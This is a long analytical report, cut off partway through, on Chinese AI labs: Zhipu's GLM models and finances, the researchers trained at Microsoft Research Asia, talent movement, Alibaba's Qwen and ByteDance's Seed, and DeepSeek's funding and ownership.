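Before it worked on chatbots, Tang's group was known for AMiner, a search engine for scientific papers and their authors, and Zhipu's early business grew out of that work. The company now says that its sole objective since 2019 has been "enabling machines to think like humans", which overstates the ambition of its first years. But Tang and his colleagues had moved to large language models by 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so Zhipu has a better claim to that mission than companies that adopted AGI as a goal in 2023.

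The group's first important result in this field was GLM (General Language Model), a training method from 2021. A model like GPT-3 predicts each token from the text before it. Google's BERT, the standard tool for analysing text at the time, uses the words on both sides of a gap, but it is poor at writing. GLM combined the two approaches by removing several passages from a text and training the model to fill each gap one token at a time, using the text on both sides and whatever it had already written. The idea was original, but few rivals adopted it, and Zhipu's recent models, like other labs', are trained mainly to predict the next token.

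Tsinghua and Zhipu depended on each other to build GLM-130B, the 130-billion-parameter model that followed Wu Dao. Tsinghua researchers led the work, and Zhipu paid for the computing. Training ran for about two months in 2022 on 768 Nvidia A100 chips. It covered 400 billion tokens and took about 3 × 10²³ operations, as many as GPT-3. In March 2023 Zhipu and the Tsinghua group released ChatGLM-6B, a chatbot small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card, and it became popular with Chinese developers.

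In February 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5 with open weights. The model has 744 billion parameters, according to DoNews' *智谱* (the company's Chinese name), and about 40 billion of them are active for each token. Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 20 times as many as for GLM-130B.

Zhipu borrowed some of GLM-5's methods, including a memory-saving technique from DeepSeek. Its work on reinforcement learning for long tasks is more original. A model that repairs software may need minutes for one attempt and hours for another, and the chips usually wait for the slowest attempt before training continues. Zhipu's free software, Slime, lets some chips keep producing attempts while others train on those already finished.

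This creates a new problem, because the model has changed by the time an attempt is finished. For each token, the program therefore compares the probability under the current model with the probability under the older version that wrote it:

*r* = *p*(current) / *p*(older)

It uses *r* to correct the size of the adjustment, and ignores tokens for which *r* is far above or below one. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which Zhipu published under its English name at the time, says the company trained its models this way on more than 10,000 real software engineering environments.

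The results have been good, especially in programming. Feng's *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, ranked second for building web pages on Code Arena, a public leaderboard, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.4 reached subscribers on 23 November. It can interpret images and take in a million tokens at once, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

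*Zhipu's GLM-5.4 goes online* (Lü, 2026) cites developers' reports that the model passes text through the same layers several times, which allows more computation without more parameters. It also reports that Zhipu's managers expected to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in December.

### Revenue, losses and control

Zhipu could not meet the Hong Kong exchange's ordinary financial tests, so it listed under special rules for technology companies. Its accounts show how quickly its research costs outgrew its sales. The amounts below are in millions of yuan, and the last column gives the share of revenue from models that Zhipu installed on customers' own machines.

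| Period | Revenue | Research spending | Loss | Installed on customers' machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 57 | 84 | 144 | 95.5% |
| 2023 | 125 | 529 | 788 | 90.4% |
| 2024 | 312 | 2,195 | 2,958 | 84.5% |
| 2025 | 724 | 3,180 | 4,718 | 73.7% |
| January–June 2026 | 954 | 2,130 | 2,072 | 13.5% |

Some of these losses involved no cash spending. Early investors could make Zhipu buy back their shares, and accounting rules treated this right as a growing debt until the listing ended it. Excluding this and other non-cash items, the loss for the first half of 2026 was 1.96 billion yuan, up from 1.75 billion a year earlier, according to Huxiu's *Revenue up fourfold, losses of 2 billion yuan* (2026).

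Zhipu's customers have also changed. In June 2025 it had more than 8,000 institutional customers, including banks, manufacturers and public bodies, and its work included a system for managing city buses. The five largest customers provided 40% of its revenue. A year later, 86.5% of revenue came from customers who used the models over the internet, according to Caixin's *Zhipu's first-half revenue rises 400% to 954 million yuan* (2026). Many of these customers were programmers. Huxiu calculated from the managers' figures that revenue in August 2026 almost matched that of the whole first half.

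Zhipu had raised more than 8.3 billion yuan from private investors before it listed. The listing brought in another HK$4.9 billion ($630 million) after costs, and Zhipu had spent over 93% of this by the end of June. It then sold HK$31.4 billion of new shares in July. TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026) reported that it raised about $5 billion more in September, about $2 billion of it from another share sale. That would pay for many years of research at the 2025 rate, but a model four times the size of GLM-5 will cost far more to train.

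Zhipu could raise so much because its shares had soared. It sold them at HK$116.20 in January, and on 22 June they briefly reached HK$2,980, which valued the company at more than HK$1 trillion. By the morning of 20 November they had fallen to HK$323.60, as National Business Daily's *Zhipu's Hong Kong shares fall more than 10%* (2026) reported.

Unless its shares recover, Zhipu will have to repay 20.14 billion yuan of bonds in 2027, more than six times what it spent on research in 2025. Z.AI's *Monthly Return for November 2026* (2026), which Zhipu filed under its new name, lists the bonds. Their holders can exchange them for shares at HK$892.50 each, but would lose money by doing so at November's price. Zhipu has raised enough to repay them, but it could not then spend that money on models.

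A second listing, in Shanghai, would help Zhipu fund its general models. In June 2026 the company planned to raise 15 billion yuan there and spend 12 billion of it on them, according to Caijing's *Zhipu plans to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai* (2026). Zhipu's monthly return shows that it had not issued any Shanghai shares by the end of November.

The founders still have the most say in Zhipu. Eight shareholders, including Tang and other founders, have agreed to vote together. They held 30.2% of the shares at the listing, while government bodies held 4.9% and Tsinghua 3.5%, according to *Built and Owned* (2026), a study by WireScreen, which analyses Chinese corporate records. Zhipu has since issued about 11% more shares, so the group's stake has dropped to roughly 27% unless its members bought some of them. That is usually enough to win a vote when the other shares are spread among many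 holders, but those holders could outvote the group if they united.

### How the need for revenue affects Zhipu's research

Zhipu's early contracts probably distracted it from research more than its current business does. Each installation needed engineers to adapt the model to one customer's machines and data, and this work did little to improve the next model. Zhipu also spent 387 million yuan on sales and marketing in 2024, more than its revenue that year.

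Selling access over the internet suits a research laboratory better, because one improved model serves every customer. It has also led Zhipu to concentrate on coding and on tasks that take hours, because programmers use far more tokens than people who chat. The company even expresses the value of AGI as the highest level of intelligence a model reaches multiplied by the number of tokens customers consume.

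This may not harm the research much. Code is well suited to reinforcement learning, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also put much of their effort into code. But research with no paying users, such as DeepMind's early work on Atari games, would be hard to justify under Zhipu's formula.

Serving customers also uses chips that researchers could otherwise use for training. Zhipu wrote in its 2025 results that demand had exceeded its computing power since February 2026. It raised the price of its coding subscription by at least 30% that month, and later apologised to subscribers for unclear rules. As a listed company with a falling share price, it will find it hard to turn customers away. It relies on other companies for much of its computing, and its own capital spending fell from 462 million yuan in 2024 to 75 million in 2025. The US added it to the Entity List, which also includes BAAI, in January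 2025.

Zhipu's sales do not yet pay for its research. Huxiu calculated that the company's research spending in the first half of 2026 was more than eight times its gross profit. Zhipu therefore has to satisfy investors as well as customers, and investors can change their minds faster than the owner of a private laboratory can.

### Microsoft Research Asia

Many of the older generation of Chinese AI leaders trained at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. Microsoft opened the laboratory, now called Microsoft Research Asia, in 1998, let its staff publish freely and took on many students from Chinese universities as interns. In February 2025 the magazine The Wire China profiled 52 leading figures in Chinese AI. Sixteen had worked at Microsoft, and WireScreen found that most of those 16 had been at the Beijing laboratory. They include Zhou Jingren, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud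 business, Wang Zhongyuan, who runs BAAI, and Jiang Daxin, the founder of the start-up StepFun. The list covers prominent people, most of them well into their careers, so it is weak evidence of where younger researchers trained.

The laboratory also produced one of the most important results in modern AI. Around 2015, researchers found that very deep neural networks often performed worse than shallower ones, because each added layer made training harder. Four researchers in Beijing, led by He Kaiming, had each block of layers calculate only a correction to its input:

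*y* = *x* + *F*(*x*)

Here *x* is the input and *F*(*x*) the correction. If a block has no useful correction to make, it can leave its input almost unchanged, so extra layers do much less harm. Kaiming He's team trained a 152-layer network with this technique, which nearly every large language model now uses.

Liang Zheng complained in 2023 that nobody in China was taking the step "from 0 to 1". Researchers in Beijing had taken such a step eight years earlier, at a laboratory that gave them long-term funding and considerable freedom. Because the funding was American, this is better evidence of the researchers' ability than of Chinese companies' willingness to pay for such work.

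### Where younger researchers come from

DeepSeek's staff are the best-known example of a younger generation trained mostly in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, studied the researchers who signed five DeepSeek papers. They could trace the careers of 201, of whom 111 (55%) had studied and worked only in China and about a quarter had spent some time at an American institution. Tech Buzz China describes DeepSeek's core research team as entirely China-educated, which is compatible with the Hoover findings because that study also counted people outside the core team.

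About 63% of the researchers at the laboratories that Tech Buzz China follows had studied in China. The largest foreign influence was again Microsoft Research Asia, which is foreign only in its ownership. The site chose which researchers to track, so the percentage may not hold for ordinary staff.

Researchers also move between Chinese laboratories, taking their knowledge of methods with them. Former DeepSeek researchers now lead work at ByteDance and at the phone maker Xiaomi. When the start-up 01.AI gave up building frontier models, Alibaba took over its model and infrastructure teams. This movement means that researchers can stay in the field when their employer fails or changes direction, and that new laboratories can start with experienced people. It also means that no laboratory can expect to keep a discovery or the team behind it for long.

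About 79% of people who earn an AI doctorate in China now stay, according to Tech Buzz China and the China Research Collective. They counted 605 new doctorates in 2025, almost eight times as many as in 2015. That is a small number for a country of China's size, so the count probably covers a selected group of graduates. Those who leave and later return tend to do so after seven to ten years, so a low return rate among recent emigrants does not mean they have left for good.

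The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States from all countries has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone, according to an AI Index estimate reported in Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). If both figures describe the same flow, it had dropped by less than half before 2025. Most of the decline is therefore very recent, and it is too early to tell whether it will last.

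China does not gain every researcher the United States loses. Huang wrote in March 2025 that many skilled Chinese researchers were going to Europe and Singapore, where they saw universities as more open and better funded. American companies also continue to recruit. By Tech Buzz China's count, seven of the first eleven people Meta publicly hired for its superintelligence laboratory in 2025 were of Chinese origin. The site also identified at least five senior researchers who returned to China in 2025 and 2026 after working at companies such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft.

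## Company laboratories: Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed

China's largest internet companies can pay for AI research with money from advertising, shopping and cloud computing, much as Google pays for DeepMind. Baidu, which runs the country's main search engine, tried this first. Its laboratory did original work for several years before most of its leaders left.

### Baidu's laboratory under Andrew Ng

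In December 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto auctioned a company consisting of himself and two students. They had just shown that a deep neural network could recognise objects in photographs far better than older methods. Baidu bid against Google, Microsoft and the young DeepMind, and lost to Google, which paid $44 million. The following month Baidu announced an Institute of Deep Learning. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who had helped to start Google Brain, as chief scientist. It planned to spend $300 million over five years on a laboratory in California, and Ng would oversee both that laboratory and the researchers in Beijing.

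The group became known for speech recognition. Older systems passed a recording through several hand-designed stages, including a dictionary of how words sound. Ng's researchers trained a single network to turn sound directly into letters. A transcript doesn't show when the speaker says each letter, so for every fraction of a second the network gave a probability for each letter and for a blank. Training then raised the combined probability of all the sequences that spell the transcript once repeats are merged and then blanks are removed. By 2015 the same design, Deep Speech 2, handled both English and Mandarin. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the Deep Speech 2 paper.

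A less famous result mattered more. Hestness and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), trained networks for translation, language modelling, images and speech on growing amounts of data. The error fell along a regular curve:

error ≈ *a* × *m*⁻ᵇ

Here *m* is the amount of training data, and *a* and *b* are constants for each task. If *b* is 0.1, ten times as much data cuts the error by about a fifth. A developer can therefore use small experiments to predict the result of an expensive one. OpenAI published its own version of these laws in January 2020 and GPT-3 a few months later. Baidu did not train a language model on that scale until 2021.

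By then the people who might have pressed for one had left. Yu Kai, the institute's founder, left in 2015 to start the chip company Horizon Robotics. Ng left in March 2017, two months after Baidu made the former Microsoft executive Lu Qi its chief operating officer, and the head of the Californian laboratory left later that year. Lu concentrated on driverless cars and voice assistants. In 2023 Liang Zheng complained that no Chinese company invested heavily in basic research, but Baidu had done so in 2014. That research produced a first-rate discovery, which Baidu was slow to act on.

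### Alibaba: from DAMO Academy to the cloud

Alibaba, the online retailer, founded DAMO Academy in October 2017 and promised 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) for research over three years. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, wanted the academy to outlive the company. DAMO worked in many fields, including chips and quantum computing. In 2021 a DAMO group presented a 10-trillion-parameter version of M6, a model for text and images. Like Wu Dao 2.0, it was a mixture-of-experts model, so its size was a poor measure of its ability.

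Around the end of 2022 Alibaba moved the group to its cloud business, where Zhou Jingren, the technology chief, ran Tongyi Laboratory. The group released the first Qwen chatbot in April 2023 and the first open weights that August. In November 2023 DAMO closed its quantum laboratory and gave the equipment to Zhejiang University. Alibaba kept the research its cloud business could sell and dropped a field that would not make money for many years, so it was a less patient funder than Ma had promised.

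The cloud business is also why Alibaba gives away so many Qwen models. A company that downloads a model still needs machines to run it and often help adapting it, and Alibaba Cloud sells both. Developers' feedback also helped the team improve its early versions, according to Cheng in *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*. But customers can also run the models on a rival's cloud and pay Alibaba nothing. Some people at Alibaba also worried that open weights reduced sales of direct access to its models, according to Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead*, which draws on reporting by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr. Alibaba limited the risk by keeping some of its largest models closed, including Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max.

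In February 2025 Alibaba announced it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, explained the reasoning at a conference in Hangzhou that September. He said that AGI was now certain but only a beginning, and that the final aim was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself and surpasses people. In his account, AI first learns from what people have written, then acts for them by using tools, and finally learns directly from the physical world.

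Wu also predicted that large models would become the next operating systems and that perhaps five or six giant cloud platforms worldwide would run them. His forecast was also an argument for buying from Alibaba Cloud, so it is weak evidence of a mission like the early DeepMind's. The spending plan is stronger evidence of commitment, although Alibaba rents out much of what it builds.

### Qwen loses its technical lead

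Lin Junyang joined DAMO in 2019 with a master's degree in linguistics and rose to lead Qwen's technical work. He resigned on 3 March 2026 and announced it on X that night. Reuters' *Alibaba forms task force to boost AI development after Qwen chief's exit* (2026) reports that Alibaba confirmed his departure in a letter to staff, and that he was the third senior Qwen executive to leave that year. The head of post-training (the training that follows pretraining) left on the same day, and the head of Qwen's coding models had gone to Meta in January.

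Lin has not explained his decision, but Geopolitechs links it to a planned reorganisation. His team did its own pretraining, post-training and engineering for text, images and code, and he wanted these groups to work more closely together. Tongyi Laboratory planned to separate them by function and merge them with parallel teams, which would have left him with less to manage. The managers had a reasonable case, because Qwen duplicated other teams' work on images, speech and robotics. Some executives also called Qwen3.5, released in February, a "half-finished product". But outsiders rated Qwen highly and morale was good, so it was an odd time to break up the team.

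At an emergency meeting on 4 March, staff asked why start-ups could easily rent Alibaba's machines while Qwen was short of them. According to Cheng, Zhou said that Qwen had long worked with limited resources, and he blamed the difference on historical factors. Liu Dayiheng, who led Qwen's reinforcement learning, spoke for the staff.

Wu then gradually took over. In March he became one of three executives coordinating a task force on foundation models, the general models a company builds its products on. iFeng Tech's *Alibaba sets up Token Foundry division under Eddie Wu* (2026) reported that on 8 June Alibaba merged Tongyi's model division with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which Wu runs himself. Zhou became chief scientist, tasked with founding an institute for longer-term research.

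Qwen had no permanent head until September, when Liu appeared at Alibaba's annual conference as its new leader. Rumours about departures continued after his appointment. In November Alibaba denied that the new head of post-training, Zhou Hao, had left, and said it would sue the publisher of the story, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief's departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026).

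In March an investor told 36Kr that losing Lin's group could set Qwen back by six months to a year. Alibaba still released Qwen3.7-Max in May and had Qwen3.8-Max by September, so any delay is hard to see from outside. Liu reported that Qwen3.8-Max had spent more than a month working to improve a model's training, almost without human help. It built the training data, designed experiments and looked for faults, and over 33 rounds the score on a common set of tests rose from 40 to 45, according to DoNews' *Qwen's new leader makes his first appearance* (2026).

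Alibaba also continued to publish weights. By September it had released more than 460 open models, which developers had downloaded 3 billion times. These include Qwen3.8-Flash, which uses the design planned for Qwen4. Liu gave priority to a 27-billion-parameter model among the open Qwen4 models, and he plans later models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. If Alibaba keeps those closed, it will be giving away smaller models and selling access to the largest, as it did under Lin.

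### ByteDance and Seed

ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese counterpart Douyin, took up large language models late. Its AI Lab, founded in 2016, mostly served existing products. Before 2023 only about ten of the hundred people in the lab's language group worked on large language models, according to Leiphone's *Behind 29-year-old Zeng Yan, what kind of AI army is ByteDance building?* (2026). In 2023 ByteDance set up Seed to develop models and a separate unit, Flow, to build applications such as the chatbot Doubao. According to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*, both units reported to the founders and could ignore the company's usual rules on pay and evaluation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, recruited researchers himself and met some before they had finished their doctorates.

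The most senior recruit was Wu Yonghui, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind who had worked on the Gemini models. He had spent almost 17 years at Google. He joined in February 2025 to lead Seed's basic research and reported to ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, according to Huxiu's *ByteDance returns to founder mode* (2026). That October he took charge of all of Seed.

Until then, Seed had let several teams work on the same problem and compete for more resources. After talking individually to more than 100 researchers, Wu Yonghui concluded that Seed had excellent people who cooperated badly. He made teams share data and code, and required monthly reports from some teams that had met only once in three months. He also divided the work into Edge for long-term research, Focus for the next generation of models, and Base for the models already in training or use.

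Even after these changes, training of the next Doubao model became unstable in the second half of 2025 as the model grew, and several teams spent about three months fixing it. Seed reorganised again in August 2026, pooling the staff who prepared pretraining data for text, code, images and speech, and splitting post-training between a group for office work and coding and a group for chat. In October it also planned a department for safety and alignment, the first at a frontier laboratory in China, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*.

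On 8 December 2026 Liang made himself head of Seed, and Wu Yonghui became one of several managers who report to him. A commentary published on Huxiu suggests that Seed's results had disappointed Liang. This is a guess, but a plausible one, because Liang had told staff in August that the best language models from abroad had widened their lead over ByteDance's (Li, 2026, *Liang Rubo takes command of Seed*).

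### What Seed Edge promised and what Seed has published

ByteDance launched Seed Edge in January 2025, after months of rumours that it would found a separate research institute. ByteDance Seed's *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* (2025) lists five subjects: reasoning, perception, models designed together with the hardware, new ways of learning, and what might drive progress after pretraining and longer reasoning. Some of the proposals were radical, including a search for something to replace next-token prediction.

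Researchers in the programme would not have half-yearly reviews or the quarterly targets that many technology companies use. ByteDance would judge their work over longer periods, let them propose topics in small groups, and reserve computing power for each project. On paper, this is close to the freedom researchers had in DeepMind's early years, but ByteDance can end it at any time.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed Edge* lists only two achievements. One is LoopLM, a language model that reuses its layers, as Zhipu's GLM-5.4 reportedly does. A 24-layer model that uses its layers four times does as much computation per token as a 96-layer model but stores only 24 layers of parameters. Seed released four small models of this kind, called Ouro, in 2025. Google researchers had proposed similar loops in 2018, so Seed's contribution was making them work in trained language models that others could use.

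The other is EdgeBench, from July 2026, a set of 134 tasks in science, programming, mathematics and games. An AI agent works on each task for at least 12 hours and can learn from the results of its attempts. The researchers found that an agent's progress followed a regular curve, as Baidu's group had found for training data. They also estimated that learning speed roughly doubled every three months across successive generations of models. The programme has produced these two results in almost two years, but ByteDance set it up for slow work, and its members may have contributed to other papers.

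Seed's most influential work came from outside this list. Zhu Wenjia, Seed's first head and now the manager of its post-training for chat, described it in a speech that Cailian Press published under the title *ByteDance speaks out on large AI models* (2026). One example is VeRL, free software from 2024 that makes reinforcement learning use chips more efficiently and that many other developers have adopted. Another is a change to the method that He Kaiming's team invented in Beijing, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, *y* = *x* + *F*(*x*). All the information that passes from layer to layer has to fit into the single stream *x*. Seed's method, Hyper-Connections, gives the network several streams, and the new value of stream *i* is

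*xᵢ′* = Σⱼ *Aᵢⱼxⱼ* + *bᵢF*(Σⱼ *cⱼxⱼ*)

The layer *F* works on a mixture of the streams, with weights *cⱼ*. The network then adds the result to each stream in a different proportion *bᵢ*. The weights *Aᵢⱼ* let the streams exchange information. The network learns all these weights in training. With one stream and every weight equal to one, the formula reduces to He's. Zhu said that a mixture-of-experts model trained 1.8 times as fast with this method. DeepSeek later modified it and used it in DeepSeek V4. Adoption by a rival counts as evidence in the test of original results, so Seed passes that test more clearly than its position behind the leaders would suggest.

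### How Doubao supports the research

Doubao had an estimated 419 million monthly users in September 2026, according to *ByteDance reorganizes for AI and bets on homegrown models* (Lucia, 2026). Its earnings are harder to establish because ByteDance is private. The office version, Doubao Work, launched in August. By 18 November it had more than 8 million daily users, and business customers were paying at a rate of over 2 billion yuan ($280 million) a year. ByteDance also sells other companies access to its video model, Seedance, and about half of Seedance's revenue comes from abroad. Tencent, a direct competitor of ByteDance, is one of Seedance's three largest Chinese customers.

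These sums are small beside ByteDance's total revenue, which press reports put at about $155 billion in 2024. Advertising and shopping therefore pay for Seed, and Doubao gives ByteDance a reason to keep funding it. Doubao has begun to help with shopping directly by recommending products and letting users order them in the app.

Users also provide data about where a model fails, but having many users isn't enough. Zhu said the leading foreign laboratories get more valuable data from theirs. He cited an industry estimate that these laboratories pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. Other models may have generated at least half of this text. To get 100 trillion good tokens this way, a developer might have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard most of them, which takes a great deal of computing power before training begins.

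ByteDance could catch up faster by distillation, but Zhu gave two reasons against it. First, models may soon do more of their reasoning internally, leaving less for others to copy. Second, distillation hides a laboratory's own mistakes. If engineers add a few trillion tokens from a stronger model during post-training, the scores jump, and nobody can tell whether the pretraining was any good. Zhang had told Seed in July that it would not rely on distillation, according to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance's Seed Team Won't Rely on AI Distillation* (2026). In November he said that ByteDance would draw level with the frontier in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest, National Business Daily reported. The argument against distillation is sound, though it is a convenient explanation for being late. Doubao 2.2, which ByteDance had expected to release in August, was still not out on 7 December.

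### How the two companies choose, assess and supply research

At Seed, researchers can take a disagreement about a project to a formal review. At the end of 2025, Zeng Yan, who had joined ByteDance as a graduate in 2021, wanted to train a video model with at least 200 billion parameters. Colleagues thought 100 billion would be safer and cheaper. Wu Yonghui and Zhou Chang, who ran the work on images and video, backed her at the review. Seedance 2.0 came out in February 2026 and attracted wide attention. But Gu Quanquan, a researcher who left in June 2026, said in an interview that some technical decisions had taken months of debate and ended with the original proposal.

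Qwen chose its early projects more informally. A member of Tongyi Laboratory told LatePost that the team grew largely unnoticed within the company before 2023, which let it concentrate on the model. As Qwen became important, its managers had to negotiate with parallel teams, and a proposal to merge with Alibaba's video-model group failed. Eddie Wu's division has been in charge of the decisions since June.

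The two companies also judge researchers differently. ByteDance gives Seed's staff separate shares and looser reviews, and exempts those in Seed Edge from the usual targets. Alibaba has made no comparable public promise, and Geopolitechs says its executives judged Qwen by how much it contributed to cloud sales and to a popular app. Alibaba does promote young researchers quickly. Lin was 32 when he became its youngest employee at his senior grade.

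Neither company publishes how it divides computing power between research and customers. Qwen's researchers competed for it with paying cloud customers and evidently often lost. Zhu said that ByteDance has not invested in any other developer of general models because it concentrates its resources on Seed. Seed also has far more people than Qwen's core team, which had just over 100 in March 2026. Leiphone puts Seed's staff at about 1,000, and 36Kr puts it at close to 2,000. Even with the rest of Tongyi Laboratory, Alibaba had only a few hundred.

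Tencent, Baidu and Huawei have different reasons for developing models. Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, has put model training and the supporting engineering under Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, and has recruited heavily from Seed. It has less need to rely on its own models, and has offered DeepSeek's in its chatbot since February 2025. Baidu released a rival to ChatGPT in March 2023, before any other large Chinese company. Its founder, Robin Li, long defended closed models, but Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025. Huawei's Pangu models help show customers that developers can train large models on its AI chips.

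### Whether a parent company is a good home for research

The best argument for a parent company is that it can keep funding a laboratory through years of mistakes. When Seed fell further behind in 2026, ByteDance put its chief executive in charge and kept funding it. Few start-up investors would accept Zhang's forecast of 2029 or his refusal to use distillation as a shortcut. Corporate funding also let Baidu in 2014 and DAMO in 2017 hire good researchers before they had anything to sell. A large company can also use one discovery in several products. ByteDance earns money from Seedance in its video editor, in TikTok's advertising tools and through its cloud, so a video model can repay its cost even if no single product would.

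But the parent can change its plans even while the research is going well. Alibaba began to break up Qwen's team when developers around the world were using its models, and the team's leader left as a result. Baidu's laboratory showed how models improve with more data, but its managers had other priorities. Even at ByteDance, teams working on different products compete for the same researchers and engineers, and established businesses tend to win, according to another commentary on Huxiu. Special treatment doesn't always keep researchers either. More than 70 people left Seed in the year to April 2026, about 30 of them for Tencent, according to a report summarised on DoNews' *ByteDance Seed* page.

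ByteDance does not lead in language models despite its greater resources. The Information's *ByteDance CEO Takes Direct Control of AI Division* describes Liang's move as an attempt to catch up with DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two far smaller companies. Part of the gap may come from the decision not to distil. Seed's lead in video suggests that its researchers are capable, so the rest of the gap probably comes from how ByteDance manages them, which it has changed three times in 14 months. Liang's priority is to close the gap, so Seed Edge's researchers will have to compete with that work for chips.

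## DeepSeek's money, ownership and way of working

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supported it with money and chips from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. Until 2026 DeepSeek had no outside investors to satisfy and no parent company's products to improve.

### High-Flyer and its chips

Liang grew up in a small city in Guangdong, where his father taught at a primary school, and studied AI at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. After graduating, he rented a cheap flat in Chengdu and tried applying AI to one field after another until he succeeded in finance, as Yu (2023) recounts in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, which contains Liang's first public interview. High-Flyer, founded in 2015, is a quantitative fund, which uses mathematical models to choose its trades. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan ($15 billion).

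The fund had 100 AI chips in 2015 and about 1,000 in 2019, when it built a computer called Firefly I for about 200 million yuan. In 2021 it spent 1 billion yuan on Firefly II, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In 2023 no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 such chips, and the others were large technology companies.

Liang told Yu that a few chips would have been enough for trading and that he bought the rest mainly out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared this to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has members eager to play. Curiosity may not have been the only motive, since High-Flyer also hoped to find better ways of describing financial markets. But he bought the chips before ChatGPT made them fashionable and before October 2022, when the United States stopped sales of the A100 to China and newcomers could no longer buy them openly.

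High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large models, and named the new company DeepSeek in May. Liang said it would work on AGI and leave applications to others. He wanted to test the idea that human thought is essentially a process in language, in which case a language model might develop into human-level AI. He said copying ChatGPT would be fairly cheap because much of the method was public, but research would cost more because it requires many experiments run only for comparison.

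The money came from High-Flyer's research budget, and Liang could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan that the fund gave to charity each year. He had approached venture capitalists, but many wanted quick products and a way to sell their shares. DeepSeek was therefore independent in 2023 partly because investors were not interested.

### Originality and imitation

Liang explained his thinking more fully in a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. That May, DeepSeek had released its V2 model at 1 yuan per million tokens, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had cut their prices in response. Liang said he had only added a small margin to his costs and had not expected a price war.

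He went on to say that "the real gap" between Chinese and American AI "is the difference between originality and imitation", not the year or two that people often cited. Chinese companies had grown used to waiting for others to invent something and then selling applications of it. He thought they had enough capital, given the profits of ByteDance and Tencent, but lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people for original work. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua had made a similar complaint in 2023, but blamed companies' unwillingness to pay.

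Liang Wenfeng estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computation as the best foreign ones. He attributed one doubling to weaker model designs and training, and the other to less efficient use of data. Better research could close this gap without more chips. But he also said that DeepSeek's problem was the bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money.

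By 2026 his explanation was almost entirely about computing power. He told investors that even the difference in talent came from it, because researchers with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. By then rivals such as Zhipu were using methods that DeepSeek had published, so he had less reason to worry about imitation. The new explanation also suited him because he was raising money to buy chips.

### The first outside investors

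In 2024 Liang had no plans to raise money. On 22 April 2026 Bloomberg reported that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks to invest, according to a timeline on labindex, a site that collects news about AI laboratories.

Accounts differ on when the first round closed, but June is a better date than May. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that the deal closed in June, and a Chinese company database listed it on 15 June. The Information reported on 22 May that the battery maker CATL was still planning to invest. The Low Down, the newsletter of the consultancy Momentum Works, dates the round to May, when investors may have promised their money.

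The round raised about 51 billion yuan (over $7 billion) and valued DeepSeek at around 330 billion yuan. Liang contributed about 20 billion yuan himself, or roughly 40% of the total. Tencent put in about 10 billion and CATL 5 billion. NetEase, JD.com, two venture capital firms and a national AI fund also took part.

Liang told investors that he would ideally spend all of this money within six months, because chips were better to own than cash.

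### The second round

DeepSeek began a second funding round in mid-July with a target of 50 billion yuan, but soon paused it. According to Fortune, the company told some investors that they would not be signing agreements as expected, partly because Liang was annoyed that his remarks at an investor meeting had appeared online.

The talks resumed, and by 8 October DeepSeek was close to securing at least 80 billion yuan ($12 billion), according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly nears $12 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL* (2026). The final sum was 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Liu (2026), in *Has DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan funding arrived?*, attributes the larger target to strong demand from investors. Another possible reason, which Yang (2026) cites from The Information in *Details of DeepSeek's 100-billion-yuan funding*, is that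 Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and DeepSeek wanted a reserve in case the AI boom ended.

The investment appeared in company records in November. DeepSeek has not confirmed the amounts, but the records are consistent with them. An investment of 105.5 billion in a company worth 615.5 billion would buy 17.1%, and the investors' partnership holds 17.265%.

Tencent and CATL each supplied about 10 billion yuan. At the two reported valuations, Tencent's total of 20 billion yuan would have bought a little over 4% of DeepSeek. The other investors include the food-delivery company Meituan, the phone maker Vivo, the chipmaker SMIC and the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom. State investors provided about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round.

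### Who votes

Almost none of these investors can vote, because they hold their DeepSeek shares through limited partnerships, one for each funding round. In such a partnership, the limited partners put in most of the money and share the profits, while the general partner makes the decisions, however little it has contributed.

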